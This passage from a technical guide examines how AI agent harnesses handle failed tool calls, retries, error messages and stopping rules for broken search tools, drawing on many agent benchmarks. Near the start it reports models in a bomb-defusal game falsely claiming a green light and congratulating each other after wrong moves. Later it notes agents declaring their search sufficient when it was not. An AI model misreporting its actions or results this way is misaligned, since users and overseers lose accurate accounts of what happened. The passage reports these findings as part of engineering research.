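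Even a meaningless result can mislead a model. *GPTNT* (Parekh, McCallum and colleagues, 2026) had pairs of models play *Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes*, a video game in which one player sees a bomb and the other has the instructions for defusing it. In early trials the models acted through tool calls, and Pydantic AI answered every call with "Final response processed", whatever the action had done. The models took this as a sign of success. After a wrong move, they often reported a green light that wasn't there and congratulated each other while the bomb's clock ran down. The researchers gave up tool calls partly for this reason. A harness that must return something could instead report only what is known, such as "click sent, effect not checked".

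### When repeating a call does harm

The Halvorsen agent's two tools only read, so repeating a call takes time and perhaps costs money. Suppose it also has a tool that emails the founding year to a client, and the request times out. Woo and colleagues point out that a timeout alone doesn't show that the operation failed. Either the request never arrived and the agent needs to try again, or the email went out, the confirmation got lost, and a second attempt would send a duplicate. If the tool made a payment and the first attempt had gone through, retrying would make the customer pay twice.

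When a payment tool returns an empty reply, the payment may have gone through, so repeating the call risks paying twice. An agent can safely correct and resend a call that the harness rejected before running it.

Some changes are harmless to repeat, such as setting an order's status to "cancelled". For other changes, many services accept an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same across attempts so that the service can recognise a repeated request and not carry it out again. Without such a key, the agent should check whether the change took effect before retrying, for example by looking in the sent mail folder. If it can't check, it should report that the outcome is unknown.

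The harness should preferably attach the key itself. *RetryBench* (2026) tests whether GPT models retry correctly when the prompt states the tool's rules. In a pilot, GPT-5.6 Luna completed a protected recovery in 18 of 20 runs, but in none of 20 when the prompt also contained an invalid key. A real agent's history could easily contain a key from an unrelated operation, in a log or a retrieved example.

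The harness can also repeat harmless calls after a network fault, before the model sees the error. This may not prevent many failed runs. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tested coding agents with a connection to the execution service that failed twice and then recovered. Automatic retries didn't improve the recovery rate, because the agent recovered without them in all 102 runs, but they can still save model requests.

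### Trying again silently or showing the error

When a model chooses a forbidden action, the harness can discard the response and ask again without comment, or it can show the model what was wrong. One research team chose the first option and another chose the second.

*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei et al., 2026) gives models a limited number of queries to find the best solution in a hidden environment. In one task, the model searches a tree whose nodes have hidden values and may query only nodes next to those it already knows. The researchers enforce the JSON format, but a well-formed query can still name a node that is out of reach. The harness then samples a new response from the same history, up to 20 times per episode. If the errors continue, it shows an error message for up to five more attempts and then ends the episode. Invalid queries don't count towards the query limit.

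In the study, silent retries worked better than showing the model the error, because models often repeated an invalid query after seeing it. Listing the newly available nodes after each query also reduced the need for retries, since models had trouble working these out themselves.

A silent retry helps only if the model can respond differently to the same prompt. JafariRaviz and colleagues used a sampling temperature of 0.7 where the model allowed it, so responses could vary. If a model chooses an invalid node 30% of the time, a retry has a 70% chance of being valid. If it does so 99% of the time, the chance that at least one of 20 silent retries is valid is only about 18%. The retry formula fits this case better than it fit schema errors, because each sample starts from the same history.

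In Parekh and colleagues' game, the harness never retries. If a model chooses a button label that isn't in the current screenshot, the harness replaces the action with "do nothing" and reports the error on the next turn, along with a new screenshot. In the main version of the game, the clock keeps running while the model writes, so the intended action may be out of date by then.

When the report of an invalid action told models to produce a valid one, they tried the old action again instead of looking at the new screenshot. The researchers therefore switched to the past tense, as in "The response you generated caused you to skip your previous turn." For smaller formatting faults, the harness extracts the action if it can, carries it out and adds a warning on the next turn.

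The two policies suit different environments. A new sample is as useful as the first in the hidden-tree task because the tree doesn't change between attempts. The bomb does change, so a new observation is more useful than a quick retry. That reason doesn't apply in the version of the game that stops the clock while models respond, but the researchers kept the rule there for consistency.

Neither team published measurements to support its choice. JafariRaviz and colleagues also showed models an error message only after 20 silent retries had failed, so if they judged the messages by those episodes, they judged them on the hardest cases. The observation in *GPTNT* about wording comes from developing the benchmark, and it is unclear how often directive wording caused a stale retry.

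A compromise is to show the model the error and remove it later. *SWE-agent* (2024), an early harness for coding agents, tells the model that its response was malformed and deletes the exchange from the history once a valid response follows. The run ends after three malformed responses in a row. *Harness Tax for GUI Agents* (2026) reports a similar method for a model that operates a graphical interface. When the first response was invalid, the model produced a valid one within three attempts in 98.7% of cases. Resampling without the error message might have fixed some of these too.

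### Why a model repeats a mistake it has seen

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured the tendency to repeat a failed call in six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The models worked on simulated tool calls and on faulty programs. Gumaan compared the probability of a failed call before and after the harness recorded it in the history:

```
G = log P(failed call | history)
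    - log P(failed call | history + failed call + error message)
```

G is positive when the record of a failed call makes the model less likely to repeat that call. G was negative for all six models, so the record made repeating the call more likely. When Gumaan compared four candidate calls, the failed call's share of the probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral message that didn't indicate whether the call had worked. The neutral message alone produced 83% of the effect. The models were therefore mostly copying text already in the history, and a clearer error message would have done little to stop them.

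Telling the model not to repeat the call didn't help either. Replacing the exact call with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect. For the Halvorsen agent, the harness could replace the call with "the page request failed because it named no page". Another option is to block the failed call during decoding.

Deleting the failed attempt and starting again from the earlier history, which Yang recommends, led to the most repetition of any method Gumaan tested. It multiplied exact repeats by 2.6 without changing task success. This seems to contradict *Failing to Explore*, but Gumaan's explanation depends on the model always giving the same response to the same history. With random sampling, a silent retry can produce a different response. The copying effect also weakened with model size, so the figures probably overstate the risk for the much larger models used in most agents.

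Larger models can make the opposite mistake. Woo and colleagues tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. After a transient error, five of six models in the 7–35 billion range repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, although repeating it was correct.

The researchers then had the harness add a note with the failed call, the error and the appropriate next step. When the note replaced the failed exchange, Llama models had severe trouble stopping after errors they couldn't fix, when stopping was the right response. Keeping the exchange and adding the note as a new user message avoided this problem, although it wasn't the best method for every model. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures, this method raised success on explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7–8 billion parameters and by 10.5 for those with 32–70 billion. It made no measurable difference on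 24 tasks that mixed visible failures with silently corrupted data. Because the note states what to do, these results measure how well models follow advice and are little evidence of whether they can diagnose an error themselves.

Advice can also make an agent give up. *AgentFaultBench* (2026) compares a neutral message after a tool fault with a longer one that lists the unfinished steps and explains when to retry. For one model, the longer message did better in one pair of runs, worse in 15, and equally well in 88. The longer message included an instruction to report the task as incomplete if a required step remained blocked. That instruction may have caused the losses, much as permission to stop did in *DMAIC-Bench*, but the comparison doesn't test it separately from the rest of the message.

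Even accurate advice may be useless if the agent can't act on it. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) compares six error messages for the same failure on five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra. The agents had no terminal or browser, so they couldn't follow a message that recommended running a command. Tool developers should therefore name a next step that the agent can take with its own tools.

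### Training an agent to retry, switch or stop

*Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adds failures to existing tests of customer-service and function-calling agents. Each run follows one of three scenarios. In the first, the original tool works apart from occasional faults, so the agent should retry. In the second, the harness blocks one tool for the whole run, and the agent must switch to an equivalent one. In the third, no route to the goal remains, so the agent should stop and escalate the case.

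A call to an unblocked tool has a 60% chance of working normally. It returns an explicit error such as a timeout 26% of the time, and incomplete, outdated or wrong data the other 14%. The harness injects at most five faults per run, and at most two in a row for the same tool. These rates are deliberately severe and aren't an estimate of how often real services fail.

Seven models took ten sets of tasks each, and 69 of the 70 scores fell. The largest drop was 46.7 percentage points. MiniMax-M2.5, one of the stronger models, fell from 81.5% to 54.5% on the function-calling tasks.

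The researchers tried two remedies on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. One was a set of recovery notes in the prompt, which listed alternative tools, rules for retrying and estimates of how often runs recovered from each error. The other was reinforcement learning, in which the model practised on 937 retail tasks with injected failures and received rewards for completing them. The table shows the share of 402 other retail tasks that it completed:

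| Set-up | No injected failures | Failures, standard tools | Failures, extra alternative tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.3% | 20.1% | 31.9% |
| With recovery notes | 65.3% | 36.9% | 43.6% |
| After training | 64.5% | 26.4% | 38.8% |
| After training, with notes | 63.9% | 40.8% | 45.5% |

The notes helped more than the training and didn't require changing the model. Most of their benefit came from the fixed lists and rules. In a separate test on all 1,339 tasks, these raised the score by 10.5 points, while the estimates alone added 1.7. The notes also made runs longer, raising the original model's use from about 70,000 to 110,000 tokens per run in the tests with failures and the standard tools. Without the notes, the model took fewer steps when tools failed than when they worked, which suggests that it often gave up early.

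On runs with timeouts, the notes raised the pass rate from 12.4% to 32.5%. On runs with plausible but wrong values, where nothing visibly failed, the pass rate fell from 33.8% to 29.2%, although training raised it to 39.8%.

The study is less informative about stopping. The third scenario appeared only in training, and the agent earned no reward for stopping correctly because the underlying tests count an unsolved task as a failure. Chen and colleagues didn't add such a reward because it might have taught the model to stop too soon. The results therefore support the notes and the training for retrying and switching, but they don't show whether the agent would recognise that a task had become impossible.

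The notes also include a rule that the agent should retry a failed tool at least once before trying anything else. In the simulation, a call that returns an explicit error never takes effect, so repeating it can't cancel an order or charge a customer twice. The rule would be risky elsewhere, and a developer who copied it into a real shop's agent would need an exception for calls that change something.

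### Working out what went wrong

Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, tested whether agents can choose the right response without such notes. Their benchmark, ToolBench-X, has 1,106 tasks with unreliable tools. Each task has a known answer and at least one way to reach it despite the fault. The average scores below cover twelve models:

| Fault | What happens | Average score | Best score |
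|---|---|---|---|
| Output drift | the result has an unexpected format or unit | 58% | 75% |
| Specification drift | the tool no longer matches its documentation | 42% | 52% |
| Execution failure | a valid call times out or crashes | 33% | 46% |
| Conflict between sources | tools return incomplete or contradictory evidence | 32% | 46% |
| Invocation error | arguments get lost or changed on their way to the tool | 26% | 35% |

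Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite had the best overall score, 51.3%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 45.3%. Invocation errors were probably the hardest because the model can send a correct call and still get a bad result. It then has to treat the software between itself and the tool as a possible cause.

After the first failed call, every model most often tried the same tool again, doing so in 44% to 76% of runs. Fewer than 12% of runs stopped immediately. How often a model retried had little connection with its accuracy. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite and the much weaker GPT-4o both retried often, while models that switched tools more often had middling scores.

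Agents respond to failed tool calls differently on different software stacks. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) reports that, after injected faults on three stacks, agents retried the same tool only 18% to 24% of the time. On one stack, they switched to a different tool after 68% of failures. On the other two, the run ended without another call after 44% and 49% of failures. A developer can't assume that an agent will retry just because a model did so in another harness.

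To test whether agents needed more attempts or a better diagnosis, Tian and colleagues gave five models a second chance on 200 tasks. Ten extra rounds raised accuracy by 3.5 to 11.5 percentage points. A short description of the fault raised it by 25.5 to 35.5 points, recovering roughly 60% to 80% of the accuracy lost to the faults. GPT-5.4 Mini reached 84.0% accuracy with the description and 52.0% with the extra rounds.

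These gains are an upper limit for a deployed agent. The researchers used the answer key to see when a model had failed a task, and gave help only then. They also knew what the fault was because they had created it. A real harness has no answer key and often can't detect that a page is outdated or that two sources disagree.

The program running the tools can identify some faults, such as a timeout, a refused login, or arguments that its own check rejected. Passing this on to the agent takes very little work, and Woo and colleagues found that agents did better when the program supplied the exact type of fault. If the call may already have changed something, the program should add that the outcome is unknown, so that the agent checks before it tries again.

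## Agents that judge results useless and keep searching

A harness usually can't detect that a page is irrelevant to the question, but the model reads the page and often can. So a developer might expect an agent to stop using a broken search tool on its own after enough useless results.

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* describes an October 2026 experiment in which most agents kept querying a broken tool after judging its results useless. Where the researchers recorded the models' judgments, the models called 97–100% of the tool's results useless. Yet after five such judgments in a row, five of the seven agents answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 of 300 questions and answered only one of them on its own. When the harness made it answer at that point, it got 114 right.

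### A search tool that breaks on schedule

For each HotpotQA question, the agent has a knowledge base of ten paragraphs, including the two it needs. It can search for an article, look up a keyword in the current article, or finish with an answer. It can take at most eight actions, including the final answer, and a run that uses them all without answering counts as wrong.

The harness breaks the tool by replacing the real result with a paragraph from another question's knowledge base. It uses six schedules: the tool works throughout, fails throughout, fails for the first one, two or three results and then recovers, or works twice and fails from the third result on. An agent that always leaves the tool early loses questions where it would have recovered, and an agent that never leaves loses questions where the tool stays broken. An agent's success rate is its average over all six schedules.

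To record the model's judgment of each result without changing what it did next, the researchers copied the conversation after the result, asked the model in the copy whether the result was useful, and discarded the copy after a one-word reply. For the open models, these replies matched the judgments in the models' written reasoning 87–96% of the time.

Most of the models did not call every result useless. When the search first returned a paragraph with the needed facts, these models recognised it in 77–98% of cases, except Qwen2.5-7B, which did so in 57%. But Search-R1, a small agent trained with reinforcement learning to search, called 89% of a working tool's results useless, so its verdicts on the broken tool mean little.

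Too much optimism about continuing doesn't explain the extra searching either. The researchers asked three small models to estimate their chances of success if they continued and if they answered at once. Qwen3-8B overestimated its chances if it continued, but Qwen2.5-7B overestimated its chances if it answered at once, and Llama-3.1-8B underestimated them. Even when their own estimates favoured answering at once, Llama-3.1-8B did so only about 5% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B about 11%.

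These three models would have done better to stop searching after judging five results in a row useless. Answering immediately at that point was right 15–17% of the time, while continuing succeeded at most 7% of the time and used about two and a half more tool calls. The comparison somewhat favors stopping, because no tool in these runs recovered after five failures.

A similar gap appears in a task without a search tool. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) had four models manage an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. The models identified 84–88% of hidden problems such as port congestion, typically within a week. Two of them still ended with higher costs than a fixed ordering rule that used none of the warning signs, even though they had identified the problems slightly faster than the other two. Some of their responses cost more than the damage they prevented, so a model that diagnoses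 a problem correctly can also err by doing too much.

### Comparing agents at the same step

Agents that stop for different reasons can have the same success rate. With a budget of eight actions, an agent that always waits until its last action to answer can get as many questions right as one that answers after five useless results. The two differ in how many calls they make and in how they respond when the budget changes.

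One preregistered measure is whether agents answer more often after four or five failures than after one or two. If the tool is broken from the start, failures increase with steps, so an agent can score high without counting failures. A simulated agent that always answers at its sixth action scores +0.50, while one that answers after five useless results scores +0.44.

The main measure, Δ, therefore compares decisions at the same step:

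```
Δ = P(answer | every result so far judged useless)
    - P(answer | latest result judged useless, an earlier one useful)
```

Suppose two runs have each produced five results. The model judged all five useless in the first run, but judged the second result useful in the other. Both agents have just seen a useless result and are about to take their sixth action. An agent that stops after five results, whatever their quality, answers in both runs, so Δ is zero. An agent that stops after five useless results answers only in the first, so Δ is positive. The researchers averaged this difference over decisions after three to six results and excluded the final action, where a deadline alone might prompt an answer.

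A negative Δ isn't necessarily a fault, because an agent with one useful result has something to base an answer on and may sensibly answer sooner. To separate this effect from that of useless results, the researchers estimated how each additional result judged useless changed the chance of answering, accounting for earlier useful results. For the three small models, the chance fell by one or two percentage points with each such result, although the uncertainty includes no change in several cases. Results judged useless therefore did not make these agents more likely to answer.

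The researchers defined Δ after seeing earlier results on the same questions, which would normally be a reason for caution, but they then registered it as the primary measure for 300 new questions. All 19 of their tests on those questions came out as predicted.

### What the agents do when the prompt tells them more

The basic prompt leaves out the limit of eight actions and the rule that a missing answer counts as wrong. It also doesn't mention that the agent may answer from memory. An agent that knows none of this has some reason to keep searching, so the researchers tried several additions. The table shows average success over the six schedules, with Δ in parentheses:

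| Set-up | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 19.2% (−0.11) | 26.3% (−0.02) | 44.8% (−0.06) | 50.9% (−0.07) |
| Permission to answer from memory | 21.3% (−0.16) | 26.9% (−0.19) | 42.3% (−0.32) | 51.7% (+0.01) |
| Permission and stated budget | 32.8% (−0.18) | 31.2% (−0.10) | 46.4% (−0.20) | 58.1% (0.00) |
| Permission and the rule in words | 20.6% (−0.31) | 26.7% (+0.09) | 43.9% (−0.18) | 52.6% (+0.08) |
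| Permission, stated budget and price per call | 32.6% (−0.18) | 31.7% (−0.17) | 45.8% (−0.19) | 57.5% (+0.09) |
| Running count | 36.0% (−0.24) | 26.6% (−0.14) | 42.6% (−0.15) | – |
| Enforced rule | 23.7% (+0.33) | 32.8% (+0.37) | 47.4% (+0.33) | 57.2% (+0.33) |
| Enforced rule and stated budget | 37.5% (+0.21) | 33.7% (+0.27) | 47.8% (+0.20) | 57.8% (+0.19) |

Permission alone did little for most models. Qwen3-8B did start to answer earlier, and its success with a permanently broken tool rose from 0.7% to 20.0%. But when the tool recovered after three failures, its success fell from 50.0% to 36.7%, because it answered 55% of those questions before it had seen a real result.

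Stating the budget helped every model. The prompt gave the limit and the penalty for not answering, and a counter after each result showed how many actions remained. For Llama and both Qwen3 models, this worked about as well as the enforced rule, in which the harness ends the search after five useless results. For Qwen2.5-7B, it did nine points better. That model often answers after one useless result, before the enforced rule can take effect, and the stated budget kept it searching.

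The small models treated the limit as a deadline. With a permanently broken tool, 51–79% of their answers came with the last action. The researchers then doubled the budget to 16 actions and ran the same questions with the broken tool again. The table gives the median action at which the agents answered and the average number of tool calls:

| Model | Stated budget: answer | Stated budget: calls | Enforced rule: answer | Enforced rule: calls |
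|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 → 16 | 6.8 → 13.4 | 2 → 2 | 2.8 → 2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 → 16 | 7.0 → 14.4 | 6 → 6 | 5.1 → 5.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 → 16 | 5.8 → 12.0 | 6 → 6 | 5.1 → 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6 → 7 | 4.6 → 6.7 | 6 → 6 | 5.0 → 5.0 |

With the stated budget, the small models made about twice as many calls to a tool that never worked, and no model's success rate on those questions changed by more than two percentage points. The deadline affected Qwen3-32B less, but it still made 46% more calls. The enforced rule stopped the search at the same point under both budgets.

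So if a developer states a generous budget as a safety margin, the agent may use all of it. A tight budget can leave questions unanswered. With eight actions and a broken tool, the small models gave no answer to 22–42% of questions despite the counter. *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026) reports the same problem with working tools. Its agent was told its budget at the start and warned when it had used about 80%. With ten calls, it still ran out before answering on 62 of 148 questions, compared with three when it had thirty.

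The same cue can help agents that stop too early, because it keeps them going. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) allowed Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 searches and 100 page visits per question on a hard web-search test, but it used about 14 searches and one page visit. A running display of the remaining budget, with brief advice on how to use it, raised accuracy from 12.6% to 14.6%. Accuracy also rose by 1.0 to 2.6 points in the other eight combinations of model and test.

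Writing the rule into the prompt was much less effective than enforcing it. The prompt told the agents to stop searching and answer from their own knowledge after five useless results in a row. Llama and Qwen3-32B partly followed this instruction, while the other two models answered early regardless of how they had judged the results. No model did as well as it did under the enforced rule, but Qwen3-8B fell short mostly because it submitted a placeholder, such as the word "answer", in 297 of 2,100 runs. When the researchers asked for a real answer in these cases, its shortfall shrank from 3.4 points to 0.3.

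In addition to stating the budget, the researchers set a penalty of 0.05 points per call and a reward of one point for a correct answer. The small models did no better than with the budget alone and still answered at the deadline. Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, did best with the penalty. On 200 questions, it succeeded in 51.8% of runs with the basic prompt, 56.1% with the rule in words, 61.1% with the enforced rule and 66.3% with the penalty.

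This is the best result for any prompt in the study, but it isn't clear what produced it. The prompt with the price also contained the budget and the permission, and nobody tested Haiku with those two but without the price. The harness had also improved. In the older runs, including those with the enforced rule, 4–5% of replies were cut off or lost to formatting errors. If the affected runs would otherwise have succeeded at the usual rate, these errors account for up to three of the five points between the price and the enforced rule. Whether Haiku answered under the price also didn't depend on the evidence. It answered almost every question, about as often after a long failure as after a shorter one at the same step.

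Losing count of useless results can't be the main reason the agents keep searching. In one test, the harness wrote the model's judgment and the current number of consecutive useless results into the conversation at every step, and asked the model to weigh continuing against answering. Δ stayed negative in all three models tested. Qwen2.5-7B scored much higher than under the enforced rule, but only because it answered early in general.

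### Letting the harness end the search

Under the enforced rule, the model still judges each result, but the harness does the counting and decides when to stop:

```
after each result:
    verdict = ask_copy(history, "Was the last result useful?")
    if verdict == "USELESS":
        streak = streak + 1
    else:
        streak = 0
    if streak == 5:
        allow only the finish action and ask for a final answer
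```

The harness guarantees a positive Δ here, so only the success rates can provide evidence for the rule. These rose by 2.6 to 6.4 percentage points for the open models in the table and by 9.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 50.1% to 59.8%. With a permanently broken tool, Haiku's share of correct answers rose from zero to 38%. In 18 of the 20 comparisons where the tool worked or recovered, the researchers could rule out a loss of more than five points.

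Some of this gain comes from making the agents answer at all. As a control, the researchers replaced the model's verdicts with random ones that were "useless" equally often. The random verdicts produced about a fifth of the gain for Qwen3-8B, half for Llama and three quarters for Qwen2.5-7B. The real verdicts did better for all three models, by 1.1 to 2.9 points.

On the six schedules, a crude word count did about as well as the model's own judgment. It marked a result as useless if fewer than a quarter of the question's main words appeared near the beginning. But the failures in those schedules were unrelated paragraphs, which are easy to detect. When the researchers used paragraphs that were on topic but didn't contain the answer, all three small models answered correctly more often with their own verdicts than with the word count. Llama succeeded in 14% of those runs with its own verdicts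 and 6% with the word count.

Asking a copy of the model to judge each result added three to five model calls per question. A harness can avoid most of these calls by reading the verdict from the agent's reasoning. The researchers wrote a keyword reader that checks the first two sentences of each thought for phrases that dismiss or accept the last result. For Llama and the Qwen3 models, the success rate stayed within one percentage point of the version with separate calls. The reader did not help with Qwen2.5-7B, which rarely wrote down a judgment.

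The stated budget and the enforced rule work well together because they correct different faults. Stating a budget makes the agent less likely to answer after one bad result, and the rule ends the search after five bad results. The combination gave Qwen2.5-7B its best score, 37.5%. When the budget doubled, the stopping point stayed at the sixth action.

An agent that gives up on a broken tool can switch to another one, if it has one, instead of answering. In a further test, agents also had a slower, more expensive backup search that always worked, and the prompt recommended it when the main search wasn't useful. Qwen3-32B switched by its fourth action on 95% of questions with a broken main search, but Llama did so on only 17%. When the harness disabled the main search after five useless results, Llama's success on these questions rose from 5% to 22%.

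### Larger models and Claude Sonnet 5

Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that, without help, based its decision to stop partly on the evidence. With a permanently broken tool, it answered 69 of 100 questions before its budget ran out. The researchers hadn't saved most of its individual judgments, so they couldn't calculate Δ. Instead, they compared how often models answered at the same step when the tool had failed from the start and when it had failed from the third result. Sonnet was 12 percentage points more likely to answer after the longer failure, while Claude Haiku 4.5 was two points less likely.

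Sonnet was still far from consistent. The enforced rule took effect on 65 of the 100 questions, and on 29 of those the unaided model had searched until its budget ran out. With the rule, Sonnet's success rate with the broken tool rose from 40% to 51%. The average over all six schedules rose by only 2.2 points, which could be due to chance with so few questions.

Extra reasoning made Qwen3-32B stop sooner but didn't make it more selective about when to stop. When the tool was permanently broken, the model answered 97% of questions in thinking mode, compared with 11% without thinking. But when the tool recovered after two failures, the thinking model answered 47% of questions before any real result arrived. Its average success still rose by 7.6 points across the four schedules tested.

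The researchers used newer models such as Claude Fable 5.1 only to label data, so the experiment doesn't show whether the strongest models of late 2026 still have the problem. Sonnet's results suggest it may shrink as models improve. If it does, an enforced rule would take effect less often, but keeping it would add little overhead.

### Why five results can be enough

The question of when to stop collecting evidence long predates language models. QuantEcon's lecture *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* traces it to a wartime test of two naval projectiles. The standard method fixed the number of firings in advance, perhaps at 1,000. A Navy captain objected that an experienced officer might see much sooner that the rest were unnecessary. The economists Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis took the problem to the statistician Abraham Wald, who published his theory in *Sequential Tests of Statistical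 Hypotheses* (1945).

After each observation, Wald's test either accepts one of two hypotheses or asks for another observation. The choice depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observations are under one hypothesis than under the other. For a search tool that is either dead or working, the test looks like this:

```
L = P(results | dead) / P(results | working)

if L >= (1 - β) / α:   treat the source as dead
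if L <= β / (1 - α):   treat the source as working
otherwise:             search again
```

Here α is the accepted risk of abandoning a working source, and β is the accepted risk of trusting a dead one.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that 10% of sources are dead and return only useless results, while a working source returns a useless result 40% of the time. Each useless result is then 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 times as likely from a dead source as from a working one. The odds that the source is dead start at 0.10 / 0.90 and grow by that factor each time:

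```
odds after five useless results:  (0.10 / 0.90) × 2.5^5 = 10.9
chance that the source is dead:   10.9 / (1 + 10.9)     = 92%
```

| Useless results in a row | Chance that the source is dead | Chance that the next result is useful |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 54% |
| 1 | 22% | 47% |
| 2 | 41% | 35% |
| 3 | 63% | 22% |
| 4 | 81% | 11% |
| 5 | 92% | 5% |
| 6 | 96% | 2% |

One useless result is weak evidence that a source isn't working, so an agent that leaves after the first will usually abandon a working source. If the error rates α and β are both 2%, Wald's sequential test has the agent leave once the likelihood ratio reaches 49. The ratio is 39 after four useless results and 98 after five, so the agent leaves after the fifth.

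The penalty for another search leads to a similar answer. The experiment deducts 0.05 points per call, so a search with a 5% chance of helping would, on average, gain about as many points as it loses, even if every useful result led to a correct answer that the agent couldn't otherwise have given. Without the penalty, the only reason to stop before the budget ran out would be to save time.

QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald's Problem* derives the thresholds from the costs of a wrong decision and of another observation. The thresholds don't depend on how many observations came before. An agent that follows such a rule has no reason to search longer just because its limit has risen from 8 to 16 actions. The lecture also cites a proof by Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz that no other test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average.

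The enforced rule is simpler than Wald's test. In the example, a single useful result would prove that the source works and end Wald's test. Under the enforced rule, a useful result only resets the harness's count, because a source that works now can fail later, as it did in one of the six schedules.

### When five is the wrong number

The right threshold depends heavily on the source. If a working source returned a useless result 70% of the time, as it might for obscure questions, five in a row would raise the chance that the source was dead only to 40%, and it would take 13 to reach 92%. The calculation also assumes that the results are independent. If the Halvorsen agent sends the same failed query five times to a working search engine, it gets the same useless page each time, and the last four provide almost no new information about the source. A harness should therefore count only results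 from queries that differ meaningfully.

The researchers chose a limit of five failures because it worked best on 100 practice questions, where any tool that recovered did so after at most three failures. When they had the tool recover after five failures instead, the rule ended the search just before the first real result. Qwen3-8B's success rate fell from 41.0% without the rule to 19.7% with it, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 42.7% to 29.0%. Before choosing a limit, a developer would need records of how long the actual source stays broken.

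Real failures are also harder to recognise than unrelated paragraphs. In one test, the tool returned the right pages with every supporting fact removed. The models called these results useless 76–97% of the time, and the enforced rule still helped a little. The stated budget helped more than the rule for all four open models, perhaps because agents often interrupted the count of useless results by accepting a page that looked relevant. An outdated page would be worse still, since an agent could judge it useful and answer from it, but the experiment didn't include outdated pages.

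The greatest risk of taking the tools away is a wrong answer, because the agent then has to rely on memory. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right on 114 of the 284 questions it faced this way, which leaves up to 170 wrong answers where there would otherwise have been almost none. The experiment scored a wrong answer the same as a missing one, so guessing could only raise the score. At Haiku's accuracy of 40%, answering is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less than two thirds as much harm as a right one does good. For the small models, at about 15%, the limit is less than a fifth.

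HotpotQA probably makes a model's memory look more reliable than it is on other questions. Its questions draw on Wikipedia and have been public since 2018, so large models may have seen the facts or even the answers in training. An agent would remember little about a small firm like Halvorsen Instruments.

For that agent, the harness should end the search after a run of useless results and accept "not found" as the answer. More searching may even make a model less willing to give that answer. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, mixed answerable questions with ones nobody can answer, such as who won a future World Cup. As they raised the search limit for OpenAI's o4-mini from zero to 19, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off at about seven searches, and it tried to answer the unanswerable ones more and more often.

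## Checking the evidence before an agent may stop

A harness can count useless results to decide when to give up on a search tool, but that count doesn't show whether an answer has any support. The Halvorsen agent could read one extract that mentions 1934, submit that year and pass every format check. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a finding that search agents trained with reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs. More training doesn't necessarily help. In *HybridResearcher* (2026), further training raised the share of runs that submitted an answer from 49.2% to 100%, but in some of those runs the agent called its answer a "best guess" just before submitting it.

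A harness can instead treat the agent's decision to stop as a proposal, and accept it only if the evidence passes a check.

### Too little search and too much

The right amount of search depends on the question. *AutoSearch* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen2.5-14B had to make a fixed number of searches per question. On simple factual questions, one search was nearly enough. On Bamboogle, a set of questions that each need several facts, accuracy peaked at three searches and fell with more.

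Over-searching means continuing to search when it no longer improves the result. *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (2026) measured it by testing after each search whether the Search-R1 agent could already answer. The agent made 523 searches on 200 questions, 27.3% of them when it already had the correct answer. On 60 questions this only wasted searches, but on ten the agent lost a correct answer by continuing. Stopping every run at its best point would have raised accuracy from 46.5% to 51.5%. A fixed limit of four searches per question gave 47.0%.

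An agent's claim that it has searched enough is poor evidence that it has. The shopping agents in *CAVEAT* (2026) often bought an acceptable product after comparing only a few visible options. They frequently declared their search sufficient whether or not they had found the best product. A shop can exploit these short searches by choosing which products appear first.

Search agents often fail for reasons other than missing evidence. In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,243 wrong answers that eight open-weight models gave to hard web-search questions, and labelled the earliest decisive mistake in each run. Failure to find evidence accounted for only 22.8% of the failures. The largest group, 27.2%, came from mishandling candidate answers, for example by settling on one that matched only some of the clues. Another 19.1% came from accepting a candidate that broke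 a condition in the question. In a quarter of the failures, the correct answer appeared word for word in text the agent had retrieved.

Each new page may contain the answer, but it may also add another plausible candidate, which the agent must compare with every condition in the question while its history gets longer. The Halvorsen agent might find a trade directory that gives 1934 and an obituary that gives 1921. It then has all the evidence it needs, but it must still remember which year belongs to the workshop and which to the company. A check just before the agent answers may come too late. According to *Track, Rank, Crack* (2026), an agent that has searched without keeping organised notes can't reliably reconstruct its chain of reasoning at that point.

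In Liang and colleagues' study, a typical failed run contained between 5 and 75 tool calls, depending on the agent. Missing evidence caused 29–33% of failures among the agents that searched least and 16–19% among those that searched most. The agents that searched most failed mainly because they mishandled candidates or broke conditions. Liang and colleagues conclude that more search shifts errors from finding evidence to using it.

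These shares don't show that more search causes new mistakes. Suppose an agent fails 100 questions, 30 of them for lack of evidence. If more searching solves 15 of those 30, the share falls from 30% to 18% (15 out of 85) with no new errors. The falling accuracy on Bamboogle and the ten answers that Search-R1 lost are better evidence that too much search does harm.

### Checking each fact that the question needs

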